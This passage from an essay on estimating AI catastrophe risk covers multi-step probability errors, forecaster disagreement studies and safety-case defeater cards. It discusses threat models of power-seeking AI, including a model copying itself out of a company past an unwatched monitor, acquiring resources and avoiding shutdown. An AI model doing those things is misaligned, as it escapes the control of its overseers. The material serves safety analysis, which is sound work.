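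He thinks their worst mistake is failing to condition on the earlier steps. If Trump had already won that many contests, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so his later chances were better. People may also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. And they tend to give middling probabilities to every step, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps.

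Nate Soares made the same complaint about Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report. Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps, with a shorter version in three, and estimated its probability at about 5% by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares points out that a person who gives every step about 50% will get about 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

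Soares's own figures for the three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. When he tried the six-step version, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had made the mistake himself. But eight points is a small part of the gap between 77% and 5%. The two men mostly disagreed about the steps themselves, especially about how hard alignment is, and changing the format would not have removed that disagreement.

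Carlsmith answered that some events really do need several unlikely things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument where its parts are separate and to make any common cause its own step. He also doubted that most of the danger lay in scenarios his steps had left out. About a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

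Pessimists can also misuse arguments that are split into steps. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers are careful. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. Listing separate dangers has a similar effect, since six independent dangers that each have a 50% chance of causing disaster make disaster 98% likely.

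Some readers thought Yudkowsky went too far in calling the method a fallacy. One who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. The example Yudkowsky criticized most harshly was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's long chain of estimates about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and several readers complained that Yudkowsky hadn't shown where the estimates went wrong. If they were right, he had treated Kaufman's estimate much as the critic first treated the engineer's plan.

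### Condition, count other routes, and guess the total

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, but the four midpoints for the engineer's plan may not be. Suppose the company is equally likely to be careful, with the lowest figure at every step, or careless, with the highest. The chance that all four steps go wrong is then the average of 0.18% and 30.2%, or about 15%, almost three times the 5.4% from the midpoints. The midpoints give too low a result because each step that goes wrong makes it more likely that the company is careless. Conditioned on the earlier steps, the four probabilities are 50%, 48%, 83% and 77%.

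It helps to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and ask what would explain them. If five reviewers missed a flaw, they may have been in a hurry, and the people watching the monitor may be too. Or the flaw may be very subtle, which would make the model less likely to find it as well. So conditioning on the earlier steps can either raise or lower the probability of a later one.

The critic should also count other routes to the same consequence. A thief might steal the model's files, or an employee might connect the machine by accident. If there is a 3% chance that at least one of these happens, independent of her original route, the total rises from 5.4% to about 8.2%. If blocking her original route would hardly make her feel safer, she has left out something important.

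As a last check, she can guess the total before she looks at the steps. If her guess is 20% and the steps multiply to 5%, she shouldn't average the two. She may have missed a route or forgotten to condition each step on the earlier ones, or her guess may come from a general dread of AI that has little to do with this plan. If she can't find the reason for the gap, she should report both numbers.

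### Forecasters who disagree about AI

It is harder to find a drill for the whole future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to find nearer events that would change people's minds about that future. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. They asked what would most change each person's view of the danger and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version on a forecasting site, gives the study's "ultimate question" as whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

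In a conditional tree, forecasters estimate the answer to the ultimate question twice for each earlier event, once supposing the event happens and once supposing it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster's current estimate for the ultimate question is 10%, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will have to shut down a power-seeking AI by some date. She would raise her estimate to 30% if that happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't, so learning whether it happened would move her estimate by 8 points on average. A more dramatic event might raise her estimate to 60%, but if she gives that event only a 1% chance, the average movement is just 1 point. The alarming scenarios that people like to argue about can therefore be poor tests if they are very unlikely.

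Eight superforecasters made estimates of this kind. By their estimates, the interview questions that would have answers by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The panel was small, though, and the measure depends on forecasters knowing how they would react to news. They may underestimate their reactions, as the students in the Clinton experiment seemed to.

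In April and May 2023, the institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. It later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions that would change their minds the most and could be answered by 2030.

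Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That finding would worry the sceptics, who generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if the answer was no, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing. The participants still expected the answer to close only about one point of the twenty-point gap.

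This result suggests that a good test is unlikely to settle the argument. The odds the two groups gave differ by a factor of about 200, so closing the gap would take either very strong evidence or many independent pieces of it. The groups also mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. The critic and the engineer should each choose a test, since a result that persuades one may not persuade the other.

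The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. When asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, which would not have been clear from an argument without a date.

### Writing doubts into a safety case

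A company can keep claims like the critic's in its safety case, next to the evidence they challenge. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings surprises that make it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

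OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out the company's current rules. A model starts in research, then goes to staff for everyday work, and finally to the public. Before each move, it has to pass a safety review that covers the safeguards as well as the model, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. It had already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

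Reviewers can weigh a doubt only if someone has written it down clearly. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related documentation and designed a standard card for recording such doubts, which are called defeaters. They had noticed that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." Nobody can refute a doubt like that, because it doesn't specify where or when the system would fail.

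One of their own cards concerns a drone that is supposed to detect and avoid other aircraft. When its sensors disagree, it can switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card records that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, in conditions such as glare near the horizon. It also gives a partial remedy, which isn't available on every drone, and describes the danger that remains. An engineer who has never met the person who raised the doubt could test it.

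A card for the engineer's plan might look like this after the failed drill. The two entries about future results are additions to the template.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | Staff can stop the model before copies leave the company |
| Doubt | Nobody reads the monitor's flags at night |
| Reason | Testers copied a file out at 2 a.m. on a Saturday |
| Response | An automatic cut-off |
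| Result that would close the doubt | The cut-off works in ten surprise drills in a row |
| Result that would delay the launch | It fails once |
| Remaining risk | The model might copy itself too slowly to trigger the cut-off |

The critic's original remark would fill in only the second row. The numbers also need justification, because a cut-off that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row.

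Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records many minor doubts and omits the serious ones, so that its safety case looks more robust than it is. Critics could also abuse the system by submitting hundreds of vague objections that someone has to answer. Letting outsiders add cards would help with the omissions, and requiring a reason on every card would help with the vague objections. The company should also keep the cards it rejects, along with its reasons. The template is fairly untested, since the paper works through only two cases and leaves user trials for later.

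With dozens of cards, somebody has to decide which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues, whose 2025 work on a cyberattack safety case showed how quickly small doubts add up, propose a way for developers to set those priorities. They found confidence hard to quantify, but trying to do so could improve the safety case. That is probably the best reason to estimate the four steps for the engineer's plan as well. The 5.4% figure deserves little weight, but calculating it showed that the drill was worth running.

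A critic can also record a suspicion that nobody can yet explain. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves an AI system should write a statement of what they understand about it, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. The statement has a place for unease, which the paper treats as a reason to look for a specific defeater. If the critic had felt uneasy about the plan without knowing why, she could have written that down, and someone could have spent a week looking for the cause. Her unease wouldn't have counted as evidence of a flaw until they found one.

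They tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The safety case included a claim about taking the agent offline if something went wrong. They recorded three challenges to its timing: staff might respond too slowly, the AI might become more capable in the meantime, and some of its code might already be inside robots customers had bought. The last would be easy to overlook, because switching off the agent doesn't remove code it has already written. They also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the evidence is more theoretical. They designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands a case, but haven't yet given them to anyone.

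### Faults to look for

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The claim isn't about this plan | The speaker could have made it before reading the plan |
| A supposition has become a forecast | "Suppose they missed it" turns into "they missed it", with no new evidence |
| The claim has no date | Every safe year counts as "not yet" |
| Only one kind of result counts | The speaker can say what would raise the estimate but not what would lower it |
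| The steps aren't conditional | Learning that the early steps had happened wouldn't change the later figures |
| The number of steps drives the answer | The total keeps shrinking as someone splits the steps further |
| A route is missing | Blocking every listed route would leave the speaker almost as worried |
| The doubt has no scope | Nobody can say where, when or how the failure would happen |
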